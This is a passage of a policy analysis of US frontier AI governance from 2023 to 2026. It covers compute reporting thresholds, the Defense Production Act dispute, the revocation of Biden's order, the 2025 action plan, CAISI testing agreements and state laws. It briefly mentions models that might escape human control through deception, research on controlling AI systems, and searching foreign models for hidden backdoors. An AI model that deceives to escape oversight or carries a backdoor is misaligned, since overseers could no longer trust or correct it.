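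That is 38% of the threshold. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to cross it. The order's interim threshold therefore did not cover this model, although Meta rated it about as good as GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and released its weights publicly.

The total depends on how operations and parameters are counted. Counting a multiplication and an addition together as one operation would halve it, so Commerce later specified that they count as two. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, *UberWeb* counts only the active ones. Such a model can be much larger than Llama and still use less training compute.

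The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the number arbitrary and objects that it missed every model then in existence, including some already capable enough for harmful uses. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold was nearly five times the compute used for the best-known model of the day. The drafters most likely wanted to hear about the next generation of models without putting new duties on products already in use. That would have made the rule easier for companies to accept, but it doesn't establish that danger begins at 10^26 rather than lower.

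### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industrial production towards defence. Congress has since widened the act's definition of national defence to include energy, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The order relied on section 705 of Title VII, which lets the president demand information needed to administer the act or to study whether industry can support national defence. It did not use the act's power over priority contracts or its subsidies for new production capacity.

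Republicans in Congress objected within weeks. Axios (2023) reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, found it inconsistent to use emergency powers for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser, defended the reporting requirement as a way to gather information. By late January 2024, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024), technology lobbyists and conservative activists had joined the campaign against the order.

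At the House hearing in March 2024, subcommittee chair Nancy Mace called this use of the act "quite frankly, illegal". She cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states, who argued that the act allows the government to promote production but not to regulate a new technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told the subcommittee that the order had turned a law for encouraging production into one for restraining innovation.

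Mace also warned that the government might fail to protect the data and give foreign spies a list of targets. Supporters of computing-based rules also recognized this risk. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that commercially vital information about computing could become a prime target for espionage once companies disclose it to regulators.

The claim that the act concerns only production is weak because section 705 is explicitly about information. Ashley Mehra makes a more careful case in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), accepting that the section's wording is broad but arguing that any information the president demands must serve the act's purposes. A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to a Clinton order on government purchasing, asking for a clear connection between the order and the statute. Mehra also raises the major questions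 doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in a statute unless Congress clearly granted them.

Mehra supports the first argument with passages from the order's opening statement of aims on bias, job losses and the labelling of AI-generated content, which have little to do with defence. The reporting section itself covers biological weapons, software attacks and the theft of weights, which are much closer to the act's definition of national defence. Mehra also suggests that President Trump could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses if his order addressed specific foreign threats. On that view, the president may have the power to demand some of this information, and the objection is mainly to Biden's reasons and the breadth of his demands.

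The statute's text supported the order's defenders more than precedent did. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, finds the main public arguments against the order legally dubious. It also notes that Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, including one of the AI industry in 1994, whereas the order created a duty with no end date. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that even peacetime surveys under this section would intrude on private businesses. An analysis in Lawfare adds that Title VII is a collection of supporting provisions that Congress never meant as the basis for a major policy.

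No court ruled on whether the reporting requirement was lawful. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, explains that a lawsuit would probably have had to come from a company subject to the requirement, and none seemed interested. Anthropic asked Commerce for reports twice a year instead of four times, longer deadlines and secure handling of its answers. OpenAI wanted standardised questions and limits on how officials used the information. Neither objected to compulsory reporting itself. Their acceptance left the requirement's loudest critics without an obvious way to challenge it in court.

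In 2026 Trump's Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the act against Anthropic, probably under its much stronger powers to compel production. A Lawfare analysis argues that the precedent set by Biden's order made it harder for the company to claim that the act does not cover AI at all.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting duty. Two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning covered models. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reports that Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan at an event at Stanford University. The answers were confidential. According to LawAI, Commerce had still published no details of the requirements by July, so outsiders could not judge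 what the government was learning.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regular system, set out in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have worked as follows:

1. A company planning a training run above 10^26 operations in the next six months would notify Commerce by email on the next quarterly date. The same applied to anyone planning to acquire a large cluster.
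2. Commerce would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete any incomplete answers and seven days to reply to follow-up questions.
4. After its last covered activity, the company would confirm every quarter for seven quarters that it had nothing new to report.

The questions would cover the subjects in the order but "may not be limited to" them. Bullock thought this gave Commerce extremely broad powers to gather information, backed by possible civil and criminal penalties. But the routine burden was modest, as Commerce expected it to take all the companies together about 5,000 hours a year. Models trained mainly on biological data would get a separate survey.

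Commerce also rewrote the definition of a large cluster. It dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre and raised the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also specified that the threshold of 10^20 operations per second excluded sparsity, a technique in which chips save time by skipping zeros. The order had not specified whether to include it. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* cites a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order. That figure includes sparsity, and the speed without it is about half as high. Reaching the threshold therefore takes around 50,000 H100s if sparsity is included and about 100,000 if it is not.

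Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that the computing threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The public comment period closed on 11 October 2024. Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect soon unless the next administration abandoned it. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule before President Trump revoked the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* dates the revocation to 20 January 2025.

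A final rule would have outlasted the order, but Commerce took more than ten months to publish a proposed rule, which left little time to finalize it before the next president took office.

### Testing by agreement

The government also arranged to examine some models directly. Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and placed it inside NIST. The institute had no power to compel companies, but in August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for biological, cyberattack and software development abilities.

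These voluntary tests covered a model that probably fell below the reporting threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, about a third of the 10^26 threshold. But the institute could test models only as long as the companies agreed, while the reporting requirement was meant to apply to every developer above the threshold, including those that had no agreement with the institute.

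### Whether any model crossed the threshold

As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Researchers had estimated that one biological model exceeded the lower threshold. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some of the largest general-purpose models from before and just after the revocation.

| Model | Announced | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
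|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the first model in its data above 10^26. The reporting duty covered training and plans for training, so the threshold may have applied to this general-purpose model even though it was released a month after the revocation.

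Musk announced in early January 2025 that Grok-3 had finished pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes him as saying that Grok-3 took ten times as much compute as Grok-2. Epoch AI puts Grok-2 at 3.0 × 10^25 operations, so the Grok-3 run probably passed the 10^26 threshold, by a factor of about three, while the order was still in force. It is not public whether xAI reported the run to Commerce. The training cluster reportedly had about 100,000 H100s, which put it just under the cluster threshold if its capacity is counted without sparsity, and at about twice the threshold if counted with sparsity.

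Other companies may have crossed the threshold earlier without outsiders knowing. Epoch AI tracks only models that developers have announced, and it infers the compute for some of them from their test scores. When checked against models with known compute, that method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so GPT-4.5 could be above or below 10^26 operations.

### Who shaped the order

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the White House's work on AI, with Ben Buchanan as a special adviser. Rudalevige's research would predict this White House leadership for a presidential priority that gave work to many agencies. The agencies still had a large part in carrying out the order. It required Commerce to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence before setting new technical conditions for reporting.

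Outside specialists also had access. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, a research organisation that often advises the government on defence, had played a key part in drafting the order, including its reporting requirements. Politico cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had earlier worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House. Politico's report is good evidence that a small group of specialists had influence, though it can't show how different the final text would have been without them.

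The order built on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test new models before release, protect unreleased weights and share information about risks with the government and each other. Eight more companies joined in September. No one could enforce these commitments, and Bullock quotes a critic who called such promises vague, with plenty of "wiggle room".

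The order's reporting duty covered much of what the companies had promised in July. They had committed to test their models and protect the weights, and now they had to tell Commerce how they did both. The July commitments and the 10^26 threshold also both applied only to models more powerful than those already available. This overlap helps explain why the companies accepted the duty so calmly. It does not show whether they had persuaded the White House to ask for little, or whether the White House had obtained promises that it already planned to make binding.

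Few people had access to the drafting, as in a policy monopoly. White House staff, a few specialists and the leading companies discussed the subject before the order appeared, and the public got its first formal chance to comment on the reporting system almost a year later. But outsiders did not defer to this group. Within two months of the order, a committee chair was questioning its legal basis, and attorneys general from 20 states soon joined in. They said that Congress had never authorised the policy, rather than treating the 10^26 threshold as a technical matter for experts to settle.

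### Why Congress passed no equivalent law

A statute would have removed most of the legal doubt about the reporting duty. Bullock, who supported the reporting system, thought Congress should ideally pass one. But Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, so a bill needed support from both parties. The parties disagreed about whether AI required any new duties.

Mace told the March 2024 hearing that Congress was moving cautiously because people were only starting to understand AI. She argued that existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection already covered many uses, and that new ones could slow American companies while China caught up. She preferred to fill specific gaps and had introduced a bill on sexual deepfakes. Thierer wanted Congress to adopt a framework that relied on existing regulators and overrode state AI laws. Connolly praised the order but agreed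 that Congress had more work to do. So even members who wanted legislation did not necessarily want to write the reporting duty into law.

Mehra counted more than 120 AI bills in Congress, only a handful of which became law. Most of those passed as parts of larger packages, such as the annual defence bill, and promoted research instead of restricting developers. Mehra suggests that this record may encourage presidents to use executive orders as a faster way round Congress. However, even if Biden's order had stayed in force, the reporting duty would have needed Congress to renew the Defense Production Act, which was due to expire in September 2025, less than two years after he signed the order.

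## What the 2025 revocation removed and what survived it

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation cancelled Biden's instructions at once, including the reporting duty, which ended eight months before the Defense Production Act was due to expire. Three days later Trump signed a second order that left officials to decide, case by case, what to do with everything agencies had done under the 2023 order.

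### Two orders in four days

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) deals with AI in a single line. It lists 78 of Biden's actions for revocation, 67 of them executive orders. The AI order is 59th, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The opening paragraph, which gives reasons for the whole list, cites diversity programmes, the border and climate regulation but does not mention AI.

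Trump revoked about two in five of Biden's 162 executive orders in one day. George W. Bush took a year to revoke 25 of Clinton's. Because Trump revoked so many orders at once, the loss of the AI order is weaker evidence about AI policy than if he had picked out a handful. But he included the AI order deliberately. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal it, and Trump left 95 of Biden's other orders in place that day.

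The White House gave reasons specific to AI on 23 January, in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). It called Biden's order dangerous and argued that the order's requirements for companies were "unnecessarily burdensome", would stifle innovation and threatened American leadership. It also called for AI systems to be free from ideological bias. The fact sheet did not single out any requirement. The main one for frontier developers was the reporting duty, which would have taken such large companies little time. Six months later the administration said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This objection is more defensible because it concerns what the reports might have led to.

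The fact sheet also credited the wrong order with the revocation. Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed that day, refers to the 2023 order as already revoked. In March he told Congress that the order of 20 January had revoked it, in a letter printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He had to report this because Biden's order had amended an older one declaring a national emergency over cyberattacks, which remained in effect. A later president could therefore still use emergency powers, without going to Congress, to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models, as Biden had proposed.

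The text of Executive Order 14179 in the Federal Register (2025) contains three instructions:

1. The president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser were to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under the 2023 order. They were to identify any that might obstruct the aim of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance". Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed.
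2. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI.
3. The same three advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

In the review, officials could keep any action taken under Biden's order that they thought helped American dominance, or at least did not hinder it. They do not appear to have published a list of what they kept and what they dropped, so the outcome has to be pieced together from later announcements.

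### The July 2025 action plan

The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, six months after Trump asked for a plan. It has three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a memorandum by the law firm Skadden, counts more than 90 recommended actions. As IAPP's *AI in every home* points out, the plan has no legal force of its own. Trump gave parts of it legal force the same day by signing three orders, which covered ideological bias in models the government buys, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI.

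Three officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office; David Sacks, the special adviser on AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had joined the science office that spring, also worked on it. In *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that agency comments had consistently strengthened the text. As an official, he had reason to be generous to colleagues, but his account matches the usual clearance procedure for executive orders.

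Ball also called the public's comments essential. The White House (2025) reported more than 10,000 by the 15 March deadline. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that about 755 came from organisations such as companies, universities and local governments. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work. The plan doesn't mention copyright, although in his speech launching it Trump argued that developers could not be expected to pay for everything used to train their models.

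The organisations did better. Many had asked for AI training for workers, more electricity for data centres and closer cooperation between government and industry, and the plan included all three. It left out two other common requests, a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. Only a few organisations had made "woke AI" a priority, but the plan featured it prominently. IAPP compared themes and did not trace who persuaded whom, so a match between a comment and the plan may be a coincidence. The mismatches are more informative, because thousands of people took part and had no visible effect where their main concern differed from the administration's.

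The passages on frontier models differ quite a bit from the January fact sheet. In AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, the administration warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It recommends that the government test frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers. It reasons that because America leads the field, dangers found in American models today are a preview of what foreign adversaries will have later.

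Most of these dangers had also appeared in the 2023 order's definition of the models it covered. That definition also included models that could escape human control through deception, an example the plan's passage on testing omits. The plan comes closer to that subject in its discussion of research. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to rely on AI where lives are at stake. It therefore proposes a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), methods of controlling AI systems, and ways to make them withstand attack. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the plan also recommends an "AI hackathon", in which outsiders would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

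The plan also calls for guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations, at least two meetings a year on testing methods, and places to try out new systems in realistic conditions. It suggests that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. It also proposes a centre where critical infrastructure operators can share information about AI threats, and standards for military data centres to withstand attacks by foreign states.

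The plan is stricter than Biden's policy on one point, the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Biden's science office had asked suppliers to attest that they screened orders for dangerous sequences, and told federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that did. The plan would replace voluntary attestation with an enforcement mechanism. So the Trump administration was willing to impose some safety requirements, but it attached this one to federal research money rather than to AI developers.

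### What became of each instrument

The table covers the 2023 order's main outputs and some related policies that Trump inherited. "Rewritten" means the government replaced the terms but kept an instrument with the same purpose.

| Instrument | Began | Class | What happened, and status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty for frontier developers and large clusters | October 2023 | Ended | Lost its basis on 20 January 2025; no binding federal replacement |
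| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Renamed | Called CAISI since June 2025; still part of NIST, with no statute of its own |
| Testing agreements with companies | August 2024 | Rewritten | Two agreements renegotiated and three more companies added by May 2026 |
| Rules on agencies' own use and purchase of AI | 2024 | Rewritten | New memoranda since April 2025 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Kept | Still voluntary; the action plan called for a partial rewrite |
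| National security memorandum on AI | October 2024 | Kept, under review | Not on the January 2025 list; no revocation announced since |
| Controls on advanced chip exports | October 2022 | Kept | Licensing continues, on easier terms for some buyers |
| AI diffusion rule on chips and model weights | January 2025 | Ended | Commerce announced its rescission in May 2025, before companies had to comply |
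| Order on AI data centres and power | January 2025 | Rewritten | Replaced on 23 July 2025 by an order on data centre permits |
| AI section of Biden's last cybersecurity order | January 2025 | Rewritten | Shortened in June 2025 |

The renamed institute drew the most attention. On 3 June 2025 the secretary of commerce, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But the duties listed for CAISI were all things the institute was already doing: making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, and writing guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems.

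Some duties changed. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It gained the tasks of assessing foreign AI systems, including searching them for hidden backdoors, and opposing what the department considered burdensome regulation by other governments. Lutnick's list does not include standards for authenticating AI-generated content, which Commerce had wanted from the institute when it founded it in 2023. The action plan later asked CAISI to check whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

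The institute's agreements with companies continued after it was renamed. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in August 2024, which CAISI renegotiated to reflect the new administration's priorities. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with three more developers, which NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* presents as building on the earlier partnerships. The number of companies that had agreed to testing before release thus rose from two under Biden, who wanted mandatory reports, to five under Trump, who abolished them. The companies may have joined because testing was useful or because they wanted good relations with the government, and it isn't possible to tell which from agreements that either side can leave.

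The rules on agencies' own use of AI changed in a similar way. A 2024 memorandum had told agencies to apply minimum safeguards to any AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The budget office replaced it and a companion memorandum on purchasing on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline. The new version merges the rights and safety categories into "high-impact AI". It still requires testing before use, impact assessments, human oversight and a way for people to appeal, and agencies must still appoint chief AI officers and publish inventories of their AI systems. It drops the requirement to assess how a system affects equity and to reduce discrimination by algorithms. The action plan describes the change as reducing "onerous rules", though most of the old procedure remains.

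These rules also came partly from outside the 2023 order. In December 2020, Trump first told agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress wrote that requirement into law two years later. A 2020 statute also requires the budget office to issue guidance on AI. Revoking Biden's order could not remove either obligation, so the administration still had to write some rules of this kind.

The NIST risk framework also predates Biden's order, by nine months. It is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. The action plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from it. IAPP found that a significant number of the organisations commenting on the plan regarded the framework as a workable standard and wanted to keep it, or even to expand NIST into an independent regulator. *An Evaluation Framework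 for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST still maintained the framework in August 2026.

Less is public about the national security memorandum, which Biden signed in October 2024 to set rules for military and intelligence uses of AI. Trump's first order required the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda within 45 days and recommend which to rescind, but Trump does not appear to have announced that he revoked this one. Part of it certainly survived. The memorandum had made the AI Safety Institute the government's primary contact with private developers for voluntary testing and assigned classified work to agencies such as the National Security Agency. Lutnick's statement gives CAISI almost the same role, as "industry's primary point of contact", and lets it lead only unclassified tests.

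### Chips, data centres and cyber defence

Export controls on advanced chips never depended on the 2023 order. The Commerce Department introduced them in October 2022 under export law, mainly to keep the best chips for AI training out of China. A week before Biden left office, it added a much broader scheme, the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies would face few limits, most other countries would face caps on the computing power they could buy, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes would remain almost entirely shut out.

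Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The law exempts export rules from the normal public comment requirement, so the department could rescind the rule nearly as easily as it had issued it.

The action plan kept the older controls and recommended tightening them. Morrison Foerster's *A Call to Action* highlights three proposals: using location checks on chips to catch smuggling, restricting components of chipmaking machines as well as the machines themselves, and pressing allies to adopt matching controls, using tariffs if necessary. The firm also expected easier terms for America's partners, as the end of the diffusion rule had already suggested.

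Later decisions confirmed this. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each. The following month Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a less advanced but still powerful chip, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Buyers still needed permission, so the controls survived as a legal instrument, but the policy on who could receive permission had changed considerably. A table that records only whether an instrument exists does not show that change.

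Two AI-related orders that Biden signed in his last week were not on the revocation list of 20 January. One offered federal land for AI data centres and set conditions on their power supply. It stayed in force until 23 July 2025, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. Trump then replaced it with an order that also offers federal land but puts more weight on faster environmental permits. The other concerned cybersecurity, and Trump amended it in June 2025 with an order whose title begins "Sustaining Select Efforts". That order (Federal Register, 2025) still requires agencies to open up data for research on cyber defence and to track vulnerabilities in AI software, but it cuts a planned trial of AI to defend energy infrastructure.

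These two cases suggest that the administration was selective from the start. The 2023 order had become a symbol, and the party had promised to revoke it. The other two had no such status, so officials had months to decide what they wanted from them.

### Where the 10^26 threshold went

The threshold of 10^26 training operations remained in use after the federal reporting duty ended, because other rules and laws had already adopted it or later did. The diffusion rule used it in January 2025 to decide which models' weights needed an export licence, but that use ended with the rule. The threshold has lasted longer in state law.

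California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The phrase comes word for word from Biden's order. An earlier California bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same number, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million.

For models above the threshold, the 2023 order required confidential reports to Commerce, while SB 53 requires developers to publish information about each new model and to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights. The testing and security practices that developers had to report privately under the order are therefore now partly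 public. The order also covered planned training runs, which no state requires developers to report.

California's SB 53 also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves a trained model by rewarding good answers, so a model can cross the threshold after its main training run has finished. This matters because developers have been devoting a growing share of their computing to these later stages. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller companies, but the law's revenue test spares them the heaviest duties. From 2027, a state agency must also recommend every year whether to update the definitions.

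New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered cheaper models trained to imitate a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill that paired public safety plans with child protection plans, used the same 10^26 threshold, as does the FRONTIER Act in Congress.

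| Text | What crossing 10^26 triggers | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 order | Confidential reports to Commerce | None for general-purpose models |
| AI diffusion rule (January 2025) | A licence to export the weights | Only if the weights are not public |
| California SB 53 | Publication and incident reports | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Safety plans and incident reports | Computing cost above $100 million |

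American legislators probably copied the federal threshold of 10^26 operations because it already existed and companies had grown used to it. Nobody had published a scientific case for that number by then, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth as many. A common definition also makes it easier for a developer to comply with several laws at once, and for a state to answer the complaint that it is adding to a patchwork of state laws.

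This survival is modest, but it bears on who controls AI policy. White House staff and a few specialists settled on the number in 2023, and it still determines which models several legislatures try to regulate. Revoking the order ended its federal use but did not discredit it. However, legislators attached their own duties to the specialists' definition, so they did not leave the policy to the specialists.

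### A clean break or the same policy in new language

Commentators disagree about how much changed. Skadden's memorandum calls the action plan "a striking shift in approach" and contrasts it with Biden's greater caution. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, argues that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed, innovation and competition. On this reading, policy consists of the government's aims and what it requires of companies, and both changed in January 2025.

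Others also saw much the same policy under different wording. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* gave a similar account in 2026, when CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Policy here means officials' daily work. Someone who tested models for dangerous biological knowledge in 2024 could have been doing the same job in the same agency two years later.

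There are also signs of wider agreement despite the change of language. A bipartisan House task force made 89 recommendations on AI in December 2024, a month before the revocation. In a paper for a hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) notes that many of them align with the action plan, including those on computing power for researchers, AI education in schools and better evaluations. However, the president's party controls the committee, and few people oppose any of the three. LawAI also found something to support under both presidents. It had judged the main legal objections to Biden's reporting duty weak, and it welcomed the plan's sections on interpretability, evaluation and CAISI.

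The surviving policies are weaker evidence of continuity than they first appear, because each had a basis outside the 2023 order. The NIST framework and the chip controls predate the order, and statutes required some form of the rules on agencies' use of AI. Counting these as parts of Biden's frontier policy that Trump chose to keep would overstate how much of it he accepted. The reporting duty, which the order itself had added for frontier developers, ended completely, so the policy failed if the test is whether its main rules outlast a change of party.

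The AI Safety Institute is much better evidence for continuity, because nothing protected it. No statute required it to exist, and the new administration disliked the word "safety" in its name. Lutnick could have closed it, but he gave it more work instead. The most likely reason is that officials found its expertise useful for national security and competition with China, whatever they thought of the order that first drew attention to it.

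But keeping CAISI open did not mean that specialists would run it. In 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became its director and lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a *Washington Post* report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the post.

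## The executive order against state AI laws

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress often preempts state rules when it sets a national standard, but this proposal contained no federal AI rules to replace them. Five months later, Trump signed an executive order that sought a similar result without Congress.

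### The moratorium the Senate rejected

The proposal began as a ban on states regulating AI. Republicans later tied it to federal money, so a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up certain subsidies. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Senate version affected only a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the wording still put $42 billion of broadband money at risk.

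Supporters of the moratorium said a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their race with China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told a Senate hearing that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also backed it.

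The opposition included much of Trump's own party. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with think tanks as far apart politically as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a former Trump press secretary, led the governors.

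The Senate was less united than the final count suggests. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes a compromise that nearly saved the measure. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, offered to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on AI imitations of musicians' voices. The second exemption was for Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed such a law for its country music industry. Cruz said that Trump had called the deal terrific and that it could have "passed easily". Blackburn then withdrew, citing problems with the wording, and joined Cantwell in moving to delete the whole provision. After the deal failed, even Cruz voted to delete the provision. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider bill, voted to keep it. The vote shows that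 senators would not pass this moratorium, but many might have accepted a narrower one.

### What the order told officials to do

After losing in the Senate, the White House went venue shopping, as critics of a policy monopoly do, and turned to the Justice Department, the courts, the Commerce Department and two commissions.

The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), signed on 11 December, objects to state AI laws on three grounds: that fifty sets of rules are hard on start-ups, that some laws force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct in other states. The only law it names is Colorado's, on discrimination by algorithms. Because a president cannot cancel a state law by order, each instruction in the order had to rely on some other legal authority.

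| Instruction | Deadline | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department to form a task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Formed on 9 January; joined a suit against Colorado in April; merged into another task force in October |
| Commerce to list "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
| Commerce to deny some broadband money to listed states | 11 March 2026 | No sign by June that it had withheld any |
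| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Apparently not begun |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposed statement on 1 July, not yet final |
| White House advisers to recommend a law to Congress | None | Framework published on 20 March |

The task force was the most direct of these means, and the president needed no new power to create it, since he can already tell the Justice Department to bring lawsuits. The order suggests two main arguments for the department. One is that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. Courts sometimes strike down state laws on this ground even where Congress has not acted, but they accept many laws that affect out-of-state businesses. In 2023 the Supreme Court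 rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold there, although nearly all of that pork came from other states.

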